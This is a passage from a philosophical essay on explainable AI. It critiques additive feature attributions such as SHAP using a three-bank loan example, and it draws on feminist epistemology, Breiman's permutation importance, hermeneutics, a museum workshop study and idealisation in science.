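All three models give the applicant a score of 1 and the baseline a score of 0. The problem that joins second adds the whole point under AND, and the one that joins first adds it under OR. Each problem is first in one of the two possible orders, so its Shapley value is one half in both models. Integrated Gradients also gives one half. At a fraction t of the way along the straight line from the baseline to the applicant, the gradient for each feature is t under AND, 1 − t under OR and ½ for the average model, and each of these has a mean of one half over the whole line. Any method that satisfies completeness and symmetry must give the same result, because completeness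 makes the shares sum to 1 and symmetry makes them equal.

The applicant needs different advice from each bank. At the AND bank, she can fix whichever problem is easier, and her score drops to 0. At the OR bank, fixing only one leaves her score at 1. At the bank that averages, fixing one lowers her score to one half, and whether she gets the loan depends on the cut-off.

Hancox-Li and Kumar also discuss a stricter ideal, faithfulness, which Umang Bhatt and colleagues proposed as a measure. It is the correlation, across all subsets of the features, between a subset's summed attributions and the fall in output when those features return to the baseline. The correlation is 1 for the average and, if we count the empty subset, about 0.82 for both AND and OR. The applicant could therefore learn from it that the shares fit the model imperfectly, but not whether to fix one problem or both.

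### Whether the numbers mislead

A defender of completeness can reply that none of these attributions is false. Completeness is an accounting rule that constrains the shares but not the form of the model, so AND and OR satisfy it as well as the average does. A company that splits the rent of a shared warehouse equally between two products does not imply that dropping one would halve the rent. Similarly, "one half" can be a correct share of the difference between the applicant and the baseline without being a prediction of what happens when she pays her bills on time.

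This reply answers part of what Hancox-Li and Kumar wrote. They argue that additivity misleads a user who reads each number as the effect of changing one feature alone, and the AND and OR rows show that they are right. But a few lines later they write, without limiting the claim to such users, that additivity axioms impose "an ideal which does not hold in the real world". Shares can add up even if nothing in the world is additive. The criticism would apply to someone who assumed that the model itself was a sum.

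Lundberg and Lee describe an explanation as a simpler model that approximates the original, which makes that assumption easier to make. For our applicant, the simpler model is ½z₁ + ½z₂, where each z is 1 if the problem is present. With one problem removed, it predicts a score of one half at all three banks, although the true score is 0 at the AND bank and 1 at the OR bank. Local accuracy only requires the two models to agree on her score with both problems present. So the accounting defence works for the axiom, but it is less convincing for a method whose developers presented it as an approximation. How many readers make the mistake is an empirical question.

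### Knowledge from a position

The step from tractability to values relies on feminist epistemology, a branch of the theory of knowledge that studies how people's social positions affect what they can know. Feminist epistemologists oppose the "view from nowhere", the idea that an objective researcher describes the world as it would look from no particular position.

Haraway (1988), in *Situated Knowledges*, called this the "god trick" of seeing everything from nowhere. She argued that all seeing happens from somewhere and with some instrument, and that even a satellite photograph depends on a particular way of organising what the camera records. She proposed that objectivity means making claims from a position one can identify and answer for. She was just as critical of relativism, the idea that all positions are equally good, because it also lets people avoid responsibility for the position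 they take.

Hancox-Li and Kumar take a warning about formal systems from Haraway. She wrote that rational knowledge does not pretend to be "fully formalizable" and is a continuing process of interpretation that other people can contest. She also said that science has always looked for ways to translate between languages, and that this becomes reductionism only when one language is made the compulsory standard for all translations. She compared the result to the role of money in capitalist exchange. An additive explanation is a fair example, since it converts everything about an applicant into points on one score. However, she did not oppose mathematics, and blamed "antiscience ideology" for caricaturing it as exact and hypersimple. Her warning is against treating a formal description as complete, so it gives no reason to avoid formal descriptions altogether.

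In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, the philosopher Sandra Harding (1993) explained why an entire field might fail to notice such a choice. Scientists catch one another's errors by repeating the work, but repetition cannot expose an assumption that they all share. She proposed starting research from the lives of people whom the dominant groups overlook. In an example she took from the sociologist Dorothy Smith, men who left cooking, cleaning and child care to women tended to see that work as natural, so they did not study it as labour. Researchers who start from women's lives ask why women do this work and what the arrangement means for the economy and the state. Harding thought that anyone could do such research and that a better starting point does not guarantee a better result.

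Harding did not think this made truth relative. Hancox-Li and Kumar borrow her phrase "less false" for accounts that improve on others without claiming to be final. In *After Mr. Nowhere* (2015), she added that values do not automatically make research less reliable. For example, guns designed by nationalists still hit their targets. Some values do distort results, so researchers must be fair to the evidence and to their severest critics.

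This suggests that any number of reviewers could confirm a uniqueness proof based on additivity without asking whether an explanation should divide a prediction among features at all. Someone who started with the refused applicant would ask what has to change before she gets the loan, and would soon have to distinguish between needing several changes together (AND) and needing any one of them (OR). This is a good argument for varying the starting point, but it doesn't show that additivity was the wrong choice for the questions its proponents were asking.

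The two sources of the critique are also in some tension over pluralism. Hancox-Li and Kumar recommend it, including interfaces that show several explanations side by side, whereas Haraway wanted conversation that was "power-sensitive, not pluralist". A bank that gave the applicant five different charts would still decide which charts she saw and whether her objections counted. Hancox-Li and Kumar partly address this by proposing that affected people help design explanations.

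A reader can reject feminist epistemology and still accept that someone made a choice. The example of the three banks shows this, because the attributions could have measured the effect of removing one problem but gave a share instead. Feminist epistemology is needed only for the further claims that the choice favours some people and that the field has trouble seeing it.

### Whose value it is

A preference for tractability is most naturally an epistemic value, like the simplicity on Kuhn's list. A mathematician may want a unique solution because it is elegant and easy to check, without thinking about banks or their customers. Such a preference need not be political, and Hancox-Li and Kumar do not say that it always is. They allow that instrumentalism, the view that a model is only as good as its predictions, may be neither feminist nor anti-feminist in itself. They mainly object to researchers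 treating one set of epistemic values as suited to every context.

The preference for additive explanations has political effects only if it disadvantages some people more than others, as it does in the example. A developer at the bank who sees two shares of one half can rerun the model with one problem removed and learn within seconds which rule it follows. The applicant has only the letter, which omits the fact she most needs. Hancox-Li and Kumar similarly observe that a list of important features may be useless to an applicant who cannot change those features but helpful to a data scientist deciding which ones to keep. The claim that the preference has political effects is therefore plausible when additive explanations go to people who cannot query the model, but weak when engineers use them in-house.

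Uniqueness theorems state their assumptions openly, so the charge that they hide the value choice needs qualification. Papers hide the choice when they present an axiom as intuitively desirable without saying what purpose it serves. Software adds to the problem, because a package that produces a chart in a few lines of code gives its users no reason to read the axioms.

Later work supports this. Sarpong and Commey trace many of the failures of additive methods to mathematical choices that users rarely see. They list five: the definition of a feature's presence, the reference input, the path from the reference to the input, the method of perturbing inputs, and the rule for passing a quantity through a network. They want every study to report all five. Completeness is arguably easier to see than most of these, because anyone can add up the numbers, but an applicant can't guess the reference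 input from the letter. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) makes the broader point that engineers and scientists with mostly technical backgrounds build their own assumptions into explanation methods, including about which explanations exist and are useful.

### How importance came to mean prediction

To show that a field's values depend on its history, Hancox-Li and Kumar tell the story of an older measure of feature importance. Statisticians traditionally asked which features were important so that they could drop the others, hoping the smaller model would be closer to the truth. The statistician Leo Breiman had a different aim. He had left academia for thirteen years and worked as a consultant, trying among other things to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles for the Environmental Protection Agency and to identify ships from their radar returns. *How We Became Instrumentalists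 (Again)* (Jones, 2018) places him in a culture of prediction that grew up after the Second World War at the edges of academic statistics, often with military and intelligence funding, and Breiman himself spoke of working for "spook agencies".

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, told his colleagues that they relied too heavily on assumptions about how nature generates data, and should judge models by how well they predict. He measured a feature's importance by shuffling its values among the cases, so that each case received someone else's value, and recording how much the model's errors grew:

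importance of feature j = Σᵢ [ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with feature j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ]

Here f is the model, yᵢ is the true outcome for case i, and L measures the size of an error.

Breiman tried this on records of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 features each. Logistic regression, the conventional method, mispredicted survival in 17.4% of cases and ranked features 7 and 11 as the most important. His random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote, was wrong in 12.3% of cases and ranked features 12 and 17 highest. Those two were highly correlated. A forest that used either one alone had an error rate of 14.3%, and using both was no better.

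The hepatitis result depends on how importance is defined. If importance means the accuracy lost when a feature is deleted and the model refitted, neither feature 12 nor feature 17 need be important, because each can stand in for the other. If importance is measured by shuffling a feature's values, both are important. In his reply to critics, Breiman admitted that importance had no satisfactory theoretical definition and said the problem "begs for research".

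In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) explain that shuffling became popular anyway because it takes little computation, gives stable results, works with any model, has no settings to adjust and is easy to explain. To show how it can fail, they generated artificial data with ten features, nine of which contributed to an outcome by simple addition, and made two of those nine strongly correlated. With random forests and neural networks, shuffling ranked those two above three others with exactly the same true effect, and often above one with a larger effect. With linear models, the ranking was correct. The errors arise because shuffling creates combinations of features that were absent from the training data. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy, for example, shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men, and the model's predictions for them are extrapolations. Since the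 true relationship in the experiment was additive, correlation can distort a measure of importance even when the features don't interact.

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) reports that measures based on shuffling remain in wide use, and proposes ways to restrict the shuffling so that it does not produce impossible cases, such as retired children. Hancox-Li and Kumar trace this flaw to Breiman's purpose. He never intended to remove the feature, so he only simulated its removal. They suggest that the field might have ended up with a more varied idea of importance if Breiman had had different influences and less prestige.

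*Remembering Leo Breiman* lists several alternative meanings of an "important" predictor: one that predicts well by itself, one whose absence harms the others, or a member of an important group whose members predict one another. Brad Efron, commenting on Breiman's 2001 paper, asked in what sense any of the hepatitis features was important. *The Two Cultures*, a look back at the debate twenty years later, still objects that Breiman put prediction ahead of explanation.

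The evidence that things could easily have gone differently is weaker. Jones describes parallel movements towards working directly from data in France, Japan and the Soviet Union, where Vladimir Vapnik helped develop an explicitly predictive approach. Large data sets and digital computers may have pushed people in this direction whatever Breiman did. The practical advantages that Hooker and Mentch list would also have attracted users even if much of this history had been different. Hancox-Li and Kumar also present the commentator Bruce Hoadley as an opponent, but he liked Breiman's measure. He doubted that it could settle which features were important, because he believed that for any accurate model that relies on a feature, someone could build an equally accurate one without it.

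They also portray Breiman more harshly than his text warrants. They quote him as saying that the goal is accurate information rather than interpretability, a remark from the main paper, where he argued that accurate models give more reliable information about nature. They also quote him as saying that interpretability is secondary and "can be finessed", but this comes from his reply to Hoadley and concerns stock prediction and credit rating. Breiman put accuracy first partly because he thought it led to understanding.

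This history supports the general claim that practical convenience can determine the meaning of "importance", but it does not explain how completeness came to prevail, because it is not a history of additivity. The shuffling scores do not have to sum to anything, and features 12 and 17 can both score highly for the same information.

Hoadley's comment covers part of that other history. He worked at Fair, Isaac (now FICO), which had been building scorecards since the 1960s. A scorecard adds up points for an applicant's characteristics. Clients insisted on models they could interpret, and lawyers and regulators sometimes had to approve them first, so the demand for additive models in credit came at least partly from their audience. Hoadley also tried adding adjustments for interactions to one large scorecard, but none improved its predictions. The scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network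 with 2,000 weights. He did not claim that this would hold for other data, and he suspected that some of the characteristics were proxies for interactions. Even so, his result is a reason to check the premise about real-world complexity case by case, including in lending.

### Three strengths of foreclosure

Jesse Josua Benjamin and Claudia Müller-Birn claim that what people deem interpretable limits what they can find meaningful in a system. Hancox-Li and Kumar draw on this claim to conclude that other potential sources of meaning "are foreclosed", but they do not say how firmly. They could mean that a single explanation omits some meaning, that a research field stops looking for it, or that nobody can express it at all.

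The three-bank example proves the claim about a single explanation, but the claim is true of every explanation, including counterfactuals. A complete account of a model with only 20 yes-or-no features would list more than a million outputs. An omission therefore counts against an explanation only if someone shows that a reader needed what was left out. Hancox-Li and Kumar can accept this, since they ask for explanations designed around readers' needs. Giving the applicant a second explanation would also easily repair the omission.

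The claim that a meaning becomes inexpressible is much stronger. Hancox-Li and Kumar come near it when they advise researchers to notice what a formal framework "renders unsayable". The phrase is accurate within the format of one number per feature, because AND and OR both produce two equal shares that sum to 1. It is not accurate outside that format, because the Shapley value is calculated from the model's output for every coalition of features, and those outputs differ. Either problem alone gives 0 under AND and 1 under OR. This information is lost only in the last step, when the method averages it into shares. Hancox-Li and Kumar do not defend the stronger claim in general. They advise against abandoning formalisms, and ask researchers to use them where appropriate and state their limits.

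Other formal definitions can express the difference directly. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) compares Shapley values with abductive explanations, which name a set of features that guarantees the model's prediction whatever the other features are. For the applicant at the AND bank, the smallest such set contains both problems. At the OR bank, either problem is enough. Abductive explanations are also more tractable in terms of subsets checked, because finding one requires a number that grows only in proportion to the number of features, whereas the exact Shapley value requires all subsets. But they don't distinguish the AND bank from the bank that averages, where guaranteeing a score of 1 also takes both problems.

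The remaining claim, about the field, is the hardest to establish. Hancox-Li and Kumar warn that a few fixed benchmarks could steer new methods in a few directions and favour some audiences over others. They describe a standard recipe for papers: propose a method, show that it has desirable properties, apply it to some data, confirm that the results make sense and occasionally add a user study. Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of conference papers suggests that the recipe was still in use in 2023 and 2024. Sarpong and Commey call feature attribution one of the dominant ways people encounter complex models.

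But researchers have kept looking for other kinds of meaning, as in the work on abductive explanations. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) argues that attributions show where an image model looks but not what it sees there, and sets out to develop methods that show what it sees. Hancox-Li and Kumar welcomed the user studies then appearing at human-computer interaction conferences, but noted that the main machine learning conferences mostly confined such work to workshops. Their paper gives good reason to think that additivity has drawn attention away from other questions. It does not show that the field had ruled those questions out, and later research suggests it had not.

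## The case that meaning is made in use

Hancox-Li and Kumar took their warning about foreclosure from *Materializing Interpretability* (Benjamin and Müller-Birn, 2019), a five-page paper for a design conference. The paper suggested that the usual notions of interpretability may not fit the way meaning emerges in systems that use machine learning. Hancox-Li and Kumar quote its claim that what people deem interpretable affects what they present as explainable, which in turn limits what they can find meaningful. At the bank, engineers who find sums easy to interpret would send out letters containing sums, and applicants would come to think of a refusal as a list of deductions.

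Benjamin and Müller-Birn called their paper a provocation. They proposed using hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, to bring out the assumptions behind interpretability at the levels of formality, achievability and linearity. Their abstract doesn't define these levels, and "linearity" may not mean the linearity axiom of the Shapley value. They also thought that analysis only takes assumptions apart and that going further might require designers to make things, so they presented two design projects as examples.

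Hancox-Li and Kumar credit them with one concrete suggestion, about maps that group similar items into clusters. Such a map flattens data with many dimensions onto a page, which usually distorts some of the distances. For example, nobody can place four projects on a flat sheet with every pair the same distance apart. The suggestion is to show these distortions in the picture, so that viewers do not take every gap on the map for a real difference.

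### Interpretation and mediation

Hermeneutics began with reading difficult texts, and philosophers later extended it to human action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wilhelm Dilthey and other interpretivists held that actions differ in kind from natural events because they have meaning. Unlike a twitch, a wink calls for interpretation, though both may involve the same muscles.

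*Computational Hermeneutics* (2026), a paper on evaluating generative AI, describes interpretation as a repeated movement between the parts of a work and the whole. The description also suits the refused applicant's letter. She will read "minus 10 for debt ratio" as a reproach if she takes the letter as a judgement on her character. But if she then reaches a last line saying she is welcome to reapply in six months, she may go back and read the same figure as advice.

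The philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer saw something absurd in the idea that a text has one correct interpretation, because readers bring the expectations of their own time and culture to it. His view is compatible with the uniqueness theorems behind SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A theorem can determine which number goes into the letter without determining how the applicant will interpret it.

The other idea behind this position is technological mediation, which the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek developed from the work of Don Ihde. On this view, a technology shapes how people perceive the world and act. Someone who checks a thermometer before going out learns about the cold from a number instead of feeling it, and may dress differently. *Machine Horizons* (Benjamin, 2023) argues that AI is difficult for this approach to explain, because the statistical models behind an AI system shape what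 people experience without appearing to them, whereas a thermometer is a single visible object.

### The developer's neat clusters

Before the 2019 paper, its authors had found a small example of this in their own work. They were building a map of research projects for scientists in the natural and life sciences, to help them discover colleagues with related interests. Benjamin, Müller-Birn and Ginosar (2018), in *Transparency and the Mediation of Meaning in Algorithmic Systems*, describe the software as a pipeline with four steps:

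1. Turn each project description into a row of numbers that gives most weight to words common in that description and rare in the others.
2. Condense the words into a chosen number of topics.
3. Sort the projects into a chosen number of clusters with k-means, a method that assigns each project to the nearest cluster centre.
4. Place the projects as points on a flat map, using either linear discriminant analysis or a method called t-SNE.

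The team had no training in the scientists' fields and came to doubt that they could judge what the clusters meant. They therefore interviewed the pipeline's developer to find out how anyone had judged this so far. They used an explicitation interview, which takes a person back through past decisions in detail, including the circumstances and their feelings at the time.

The developer preferred linear discriminant analysis because it produced "neat" clusters, which gave "the feeling of having the optimal set of parameters" for extracting information from the data. The developer had tried t-SNE and dismissed it because the result looked bad and seemed to have no real meaning. Benjamin and colleagues concluded that, for this developer, meaning came from a mathematically elegant solution.

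There is reason to doubt that the neatness was informative. Linear discriminant analysis starts from groups that someone supplies, and looks for the view in which

(distance between the groups) / (spread within each group)

is as large as possible. If the groups came from the k-means step, as the order of the pipeline suggests, the clusters looked well separated partly because the method's purpose is to separate them. K-means also returns as many clusters as the user requests, whether or not the projects fall into that many kinds. By contrast, t-SNE works without group labels and tries to keep similar items close together, so a messy result may have been the more honest one.

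The team then decided to let the scientists adjust the map themselves, and t-SNE became useful again because its settings were easy to connect to on-screen controls. One such setting is perplexity, which roughly determines how many neighbours each point takes into account. Linear discriminant analysis offered less to adjust. Benjamin and colleagues proposed several "access points", where users could choose the number of topics and clusters, switch between the two mapping methods or change the settings of t-SNE.

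This is a clear case of a formal preference deciding what other people would see. The foreclosure was mild, since the team reversed the decision as soon as they had a different use in mind. But the evidence comes from one interview with one developer, and the team called their insights preliminary. They inferred, without asking any scientists, that scientists might find meaning in something other than neatness. The team also brought t-SNE back partly because its settings were easy to connect to an interface. A scientist who moves the controls until the map looks right may be doing much the same as the developer did.

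*Interpretative Interfaces* (Benabdallah, 2026) extends the idea that people understand a system by handling it. It draws on the literary theorist Wolfgang Iser, who held that a text's meaning comes about as readers fill its gaps. Benabdallah objects that explanations tend to end inquiry and give authority to the system, and would rather give readers something like the margins of a book, where they can intervene and write notes. A prototype, still in development, uses GPT-2, a small language model with 12 layers. Users will be able to pick a word or part of a word, follow how the model's representation of it changes from layer to layer, and annotate what they find. Benabdallah plans workshops to test early versions, so there is no evidence yet on whether the tool helps users.

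The three banks illustrate the case for handling a model. The applicant received the same two shares of one half from each bank, even though the banks used different rules. Suppose each bank also gave her a form where she could remove one of her two problems and see the new score. The score would be 0 at the AND bank, one half at the bank that averages, and 1 at the OR bank. She would learn what she needed in a few seconds without anyone choosing an axiom for her, although someone would still have to choose which inputs she could change.

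### Six people and four overlays

The map project later produced a study of how people read explanations, set in a natural history institution whose departments rarely worked together. Benjamin, Kinkeldey and colleagues (2021) report in *Explanation Strategies as an Empirical-Analytical Lens for Socio-Technical Contextualization* that staff struggled to make sense of a first version of the map. Some thought it showed how things really are, but the team had meant it as a computed suggestion about who might cooperate.

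The team wanted to know how explanations would change such readings. They drew on the philosopher Christoph Hubig, who holds that people mostly make sense of technology by abduction, or settling on the most likely explanation of what they see. The team distinguished three strategies for doing this. In the paradigmatic strategy, people follow past practice ("we always do it this way"). In the presuppositional strategy, they rely on firm beliefs about their world ("we have always been like this"). In the conceptual strategy, they try out a new way of seeing something ("maybe we can see this through that").

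Six members of staff, whose jobs included research, exhibition design and science communication, took part in a three-hour workshop before the Covid-19 pandemic. They worked in pairs. Each pair received a card showing 81 research projects in a nine-by-nine grid, a book of project summaries, and four transparent sheets to lay over the card. Each sheet showed a different explanation.

| Overlay | What it displayed | What participants mostly did with it |
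|---|---|---|
| Project words | The five words that counted most in placing each project | Solved the set tasks |
| Cluster words | The most influential words for each cluster | Solved the set tasks, or objected to a word |
| Cluster regions | Coloured areas marking the clusters | Looked for a hierarchy among the clusters |
| Uncertainty landscape | A grey relief showing how well each project fitted its cluster | Discussed how the algorithm had sorted the projects |

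The participants first used the sheets for a series of short tasks and then decided where two new projects belonged. After a break, each pair built its own model of research at the institution from modelling clay, string and pins. The pairs then swapped models and placed two more projects in the one they received.

The word overlays helped participants complete the tasks. One participant decided that a project fitted its cluster because the words "glacial" and "extinction" matched. Another thought the overlay's words were worse than the ones the pair had highlighted in the summaries, but finished the task anyway. A third objected that "zoology" should not appear in two clusters because it was too large a topic at the institution. The staff also knew "zoology" as a department, which the software's weighted string of letters did not capture.

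The uncertainty landscape led participants to talk instead about where the algorithm was "not so sure". One pointed out trenches between clusters where "the machine doesn't know where to go". Another noticed that a project could fit its cluster poorly even though its words matched the cluster's. Benjamin and colleagues consider this the most promising result, because participants used the map while remembering that an algorithm had produced it.

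The clay models help to explain some of the earlier readings. One pair took ten seconds to decide to rebuild the organisation chart. The same pair had readily accepted the coloured cluster regions, and the researchers concluded that they had done so because they saw their departments in the clusters, and that the data had little to do with it. Another pair built the chart but added the public and outside partners, and the remaining pair sorted research into past, present and future. The researchers had planned to colour the projects by department, but now suspected that this would discourage people from thinking about the data. They also recommended letting users stack explanations, because every pair had combined the sheets.

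These results come from six volunteers at one institution, and the researchers present them as exploratory. Three of the researchers who attended the workshop also analysed the more than nine hours of recordings from it. The tasks may also have favoured the words in the comparison between overlays. One task told participants to lay the project words over the card, locate two projects and say what they could find out about them. Participants who followed these instructions would appear to be using an explanation for practical ends because the task told them to.

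The team predicted which strategy each overlay would bring out, but in their summary of the results only the project words match the prediction. They expected the uncertainty landscape to bring out past practice and existing beliefs, for example, but it prompted new ideas. The mismatch counts in the team's favour, because it shows they did not simply find what they expected. It could also mean that the three categories are loose enough for analysts to sort the same remark in more than one way.

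The study bears on additivity only indirectly. Its word overlays were a form of feature importance, but they listed words without dividing a total into shares. The study does support the general claim that an explanation's formal properties do not determine how people will read it. One pair thought the coloured regions looked like an organisation chart, while the same regions led another pair to ask about research and its results, although the calculation had not changed.

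### Explanations that are not waiting inside the model

The view so far is that readers and settings affect what an explanation means. A more radical view is that the model contains no explanation at all. In *Emergent, not Immanent*, Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026) attribute three assumptions to most research on explainable AI: that the thing to be explained exists within the model, that researchers can discover it, and that their tools and their own presence have a negligible effect on it. They call this an immanent view of explanation and propose instead that explanations emerge from an encounter between the model, a method, a person and a context.

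Their argument relies on agential realism, a philosophy that Karen Barad developed from quantum physics. When light passes through two narrow slits, it forms a pattern of bright and dark bands on a screen. Particles sent through one at a time also build up this pattern, but it disappears if the experimenter measures which slit each particle goes through. The physicist Niels Bohr concluded that neither a wave description nor a particle description of light or matter is complete, and that what we observe depends on the apparatus. Barad extended this to knowledge in general, arguing that the observer and the observed become separate only through an act of measurement. Each measurement draws a boundary between them, which Barad calls an agential cut, and the cut makes some things visible while excluding others.

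Morreale and colleagues use three optical images to compare views of explanation. The first is a lens, which gives a sharp view of what is already there. They place layer-wise relevance propagation here, a method that divides an image classifier's output among the pixels. A mirror gives a partial or distorted view of something that is nonetheless already there, and this is how they classify SHAP. Their own image is diffraction, the bending and spreading of waves that produces the bands. They also write the contrast in symbols. For the lens and the mirror, the method turns the model M into a representation M′, and a person then interprets it:

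E = ψ(M′)

For a lens M′ is practically the same as M, and for a mirror it differs. For diffraction, each reading is

δᵢ = D(M, Aᵢ, Hᵢ, Cᵢ)

where A is the method, H the human and C the context. The person then forms an explanation from the pattern that several readings make together, and is changed by doing so. The notation makes the disagreement clear, since the human and the context now help to produce each reading, where before the human only interpreted the result. But the paper does not specify D, so nobody could use the formula to calculate an explanation or to test the theory.

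SHAP illustrates what is right about this view. In the earlier penalty example, SHAP attributed 3 of the 8 points to the late payment when the baseline was someone with neither problem. If the baseline is someone who already has a high debt ratio, there are only 4 points to explain, and SHAP attributes all of them to the late payment. The model and the applicant are the same in both cases, so a division exists only once someone has chosen a baseline.

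However, this shows only dependence on the method, and Morreale and colleagues also claim dependence on the person. Once the bank has chosen a baseline and a rule, everyone who does the calculation gets the same shares, including people who misunderstand them. The analogy with physics is also weaker than it looks, because measuring a particle's path destroys the pattern, while an engineer can record every intermediate value in an ordinary neural network without changing its output, then run it again and get the same values. The analogy works better for the step from numbers to words. A heat map of an image is just coloured pixels until someone adds that the model looks at this region because it has learned to associate it with cats. The person who adds this chooses which facts to include and addresses the explanation to somebody.

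Morreale and colleagues place their work alongside feminist writing on explainable AI. By their account, Iohanna Nicenboim and colleagues criticise the very idea of explainability and prefer to speak of a shared understanding between the humans and non-humans involved. They want designers to support several explanations, because no single one can suit every context. Goda Klumbytė and colleagues also distrust universal explanations, but put more weight on power and accountability. They want marginalised people to help make explanations through participatory and interactive methods. A shared understanding with the bank's system might help the refused applicant see why it refused her, while accountability would require someone at the bank to answer for the refusal.

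In the speculative design proposals of *Emergent, not Immanent*, Morreale and colleagues describe an interface for a system that generates music from text. In one scene, three tests of the system's internal representations give conflicting results about whether a passage for strings is the melody, the accompaniment or background texture. The interface displays all three results instead of averaging them, and the musician may end up revising the concepts. Morreale and colleagues have not built or evaluated the interface, and they call their framework primarily conceptual.

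### What makes an explanation wrong

If meaning emerges in use, it is unclear what could make an explanation wrong. Benjamin and colleagues cite studies in which people accepted explanations that were random or had no connection with the algorithm, and those explanations presumably meant something to them. A bank could send applicants reasons chosen at random, and as long as the applicants found them meaningful, the theory would seem to offer no grounds for complaint.

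The museum workshop contains a milder example. On the uncertainty landscape, light areas marked projects that fitted their cluster well. Two pairs began to treat these projects as exemplars, and one participant said that a light project was "significant for the cluster, the rest follows". A project close to the centre of its cluster is typical in its wording, so treating it as an example is reasonable. But the software did not calculate significance, and the other projects did not follow from that one. Benjamin and colleagues list this reinterpretation among the conceptual strategies, which they regard as promising. Their categories describe how people reasoned, without assessing whether they were right.

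Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, avoid the problem by taking the opposite view. They argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand, so how well an explanation fits the model is a well-defined question. They also require explanations to be falsifiable. On this view, reasons drawn from a hat are wrong because they do not fit the model, even if they satisfy the applicant.

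The best reply in defense of meaning in use is to separate what an explanation means from whether it is true. What someone claims by saying "it's raining here" depends on where they are standing, but whether they are right depends on the weather. Similarly, what the applicant takes her shares of one half to mean depends on how she reads the letter, but whether that claim is true depends on the bank's model. The shares are correct at all three banks if she reads them as a division of the total, but only at the bank that averages if she reads them as the effect of fixing one problem.

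With this reply, part of the objection supports the view that meaning is made in use. Defenders of completeness say that any mistake lies in how people read the shares, not in the shares themselves. If they are right, checking the axiom will never reveal the mistake, and someone has to watch people read. Random reasons are also easy to condemn, because the applicant takes them as claims about why the bank refused her, and those claims are false.

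Many people who think about interpretation already accept something like this. Gadamer denies that a text has one correct interpretation, but that does not imply that every interpretation is acceptable. *Towards a Hermeneutic Phenomenology of Technology* (Romele, 2024) defends a pragmatic, partially realist hermeneutics while accepting that language and society shape every encounter with the world in advance. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) contrasts designs that help readers keep the parts consistent with the whole with designs that encourage an "illusion of understanding", which readers can have only if there is something to get wrong.

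The reply is harder for Morreale and colleagues to use, because it relies on facts about the model that hold before anyone interprets them. They come closest to a standard of their own when they suggest that an explanation gains credibility as different methods repeatedly converge on it. This standard is too weak on its own, because agreement is good evidence only between methods that don't miss the same thing. At the AND bank and the OR bank, all methods that satisfy completeness and symmetry agree perfectly, and all of them miss the difference that matters to the applicant.

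In practice they rely on a stronger standard. They criticise researchers for giving the label "Michael Jordan" to a group of language-model features when some of these respond more strongly to air conditioners, so their complaint is that the label doesn't fit the features. In another of their imagined scenes, a developer studies how the music system treats the word "sacred" by changing the prompt and removing parts of the training catalogue, and finds that organs and choirs appear only when the catalogue includes songs from a particular region. The implications for colonial ideas of sacred music are open to interpretation, but anyone could repeat the experiment and get the same result. Morreale and colleagues can accept this and still deny that models contain ready-made explanations, because an explanation is a selection that someone makes, for a purpose, from the behaviour that can be discovered.

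Some readings have to be checked outside the model. If museum staff conclude that two projects should work together because they are close on the map, checking the code can confirm only that the projects' descriptions use similar words. Whether the projects have anything to offer each other depends on collections, laboratories and people, which several participants brought up when they built their own models. The researchers did not track the outcome of any suggested collaboration, so the workshop does not show whether the more reflective readings were also more accurate.

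## The case for judging simplifications by their purpose

Explanations leave things out, and they may also say things that are not strictly true, as when an additive explanation presents a model with interactions as a sum. Philosophers of science use "idealisation" for a deliberate falsehood or simplification that people keep in a representation because it serves a purpose. For example, the London Underground map straightens tunnels that bend, which helps passengers plan a train journey but can mislead anyone planning a walk.

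Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, contrasts successes like this map with a Dutch failure. In 2021 the health institute RIVM built a model of how nitrogen pollution spreads. To save computation, the institute assumed in the model that nitrogen from roads travelled only 5 kilometres, but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. The limit later had to be dropped because it attributed too much of the pollution to farms. The map and the model both contain falsehoods, so the presence of falsehoods can't explain why only the model failed.

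### When a false assumption works

Sullivan's main example of success is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure P, volume V and temperature T to the amount of gas n through a constant R. Physicists derive it by assuming molecules take up no space and do not interact, which is false of every gas. Yet the law captures a real pattern. If we halve the volume at a constant temperature, the pressure roughly doubles, whether the container holds helium or carbon dioxide. A reader who knows the assumption is false can infer that interactions between molecules hardly affect this pattern.

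Physicists can also work out where the pattern ends. A more accurate equation adds a series of corrections:

PV / nRT = 1 + B(n/V) + C(n/V)² + …

B and C depend on the gas and its temperature. For carbon dioxide at room temperature, B is about −0.12 litres per mole. When one mole fills 25 litres, the pressure is close to atmospheric and the first correction lowers the predicted pressure by 0.5%. When one mole is compressed into half a litre, the correction grows to about 24%, and the ideal law is no longer reliable.

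Sullivan accepts that physicists can remove the false assumption, but argues that the ideal law is worth keeping because it separates what matters from what doesn't, a distinction that the longer, accurate equation obscures. This would count against the objection that the longer equation teaches the same lesson without any falsehood, so the assumption adds only convenience.

An additive explanation becomes less accurate as the interaction between features grows, much as the ideal gas law becomes less accurate as a gas gets denser. Suppose a bank's penalty is αa + βb + cab, where a and b stand for a late payment and a high debt ratio, as before. For an applicant with both, the Shapley values are α + c/2 and β + c/2. If she treats the model as a sum, she will expect a penalty of β + c/2 once the late payment is gone, but it will actually be β. Her error is c/2, which is negligible when the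 interaction is small.

Whether a larger error matters depends on what the applicant wants to know. In the earlier example, 2a + 4b + 2ab, she would expect 5 points but get 4. If the bank refuses everyone with 5 points or more, she will wrongly expect another refusal. If it refuses only those with 7 or more, the error makes no difference to her.

### Fleisher's defence of explanation methods

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses idealisation to answer a well-known attack on explanation methods. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objected to building a second model to explain a first one that nobody understands. Such explanations are often unreliable and can mislead, Rudin argued, whereas a model that is interpretable from the start supplies its own explanation. Boris Babic and colleagues called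 the result of explaining a model afterwards "ersatz understanding". Fleisher reconstructs the objection as an argument with three premises:

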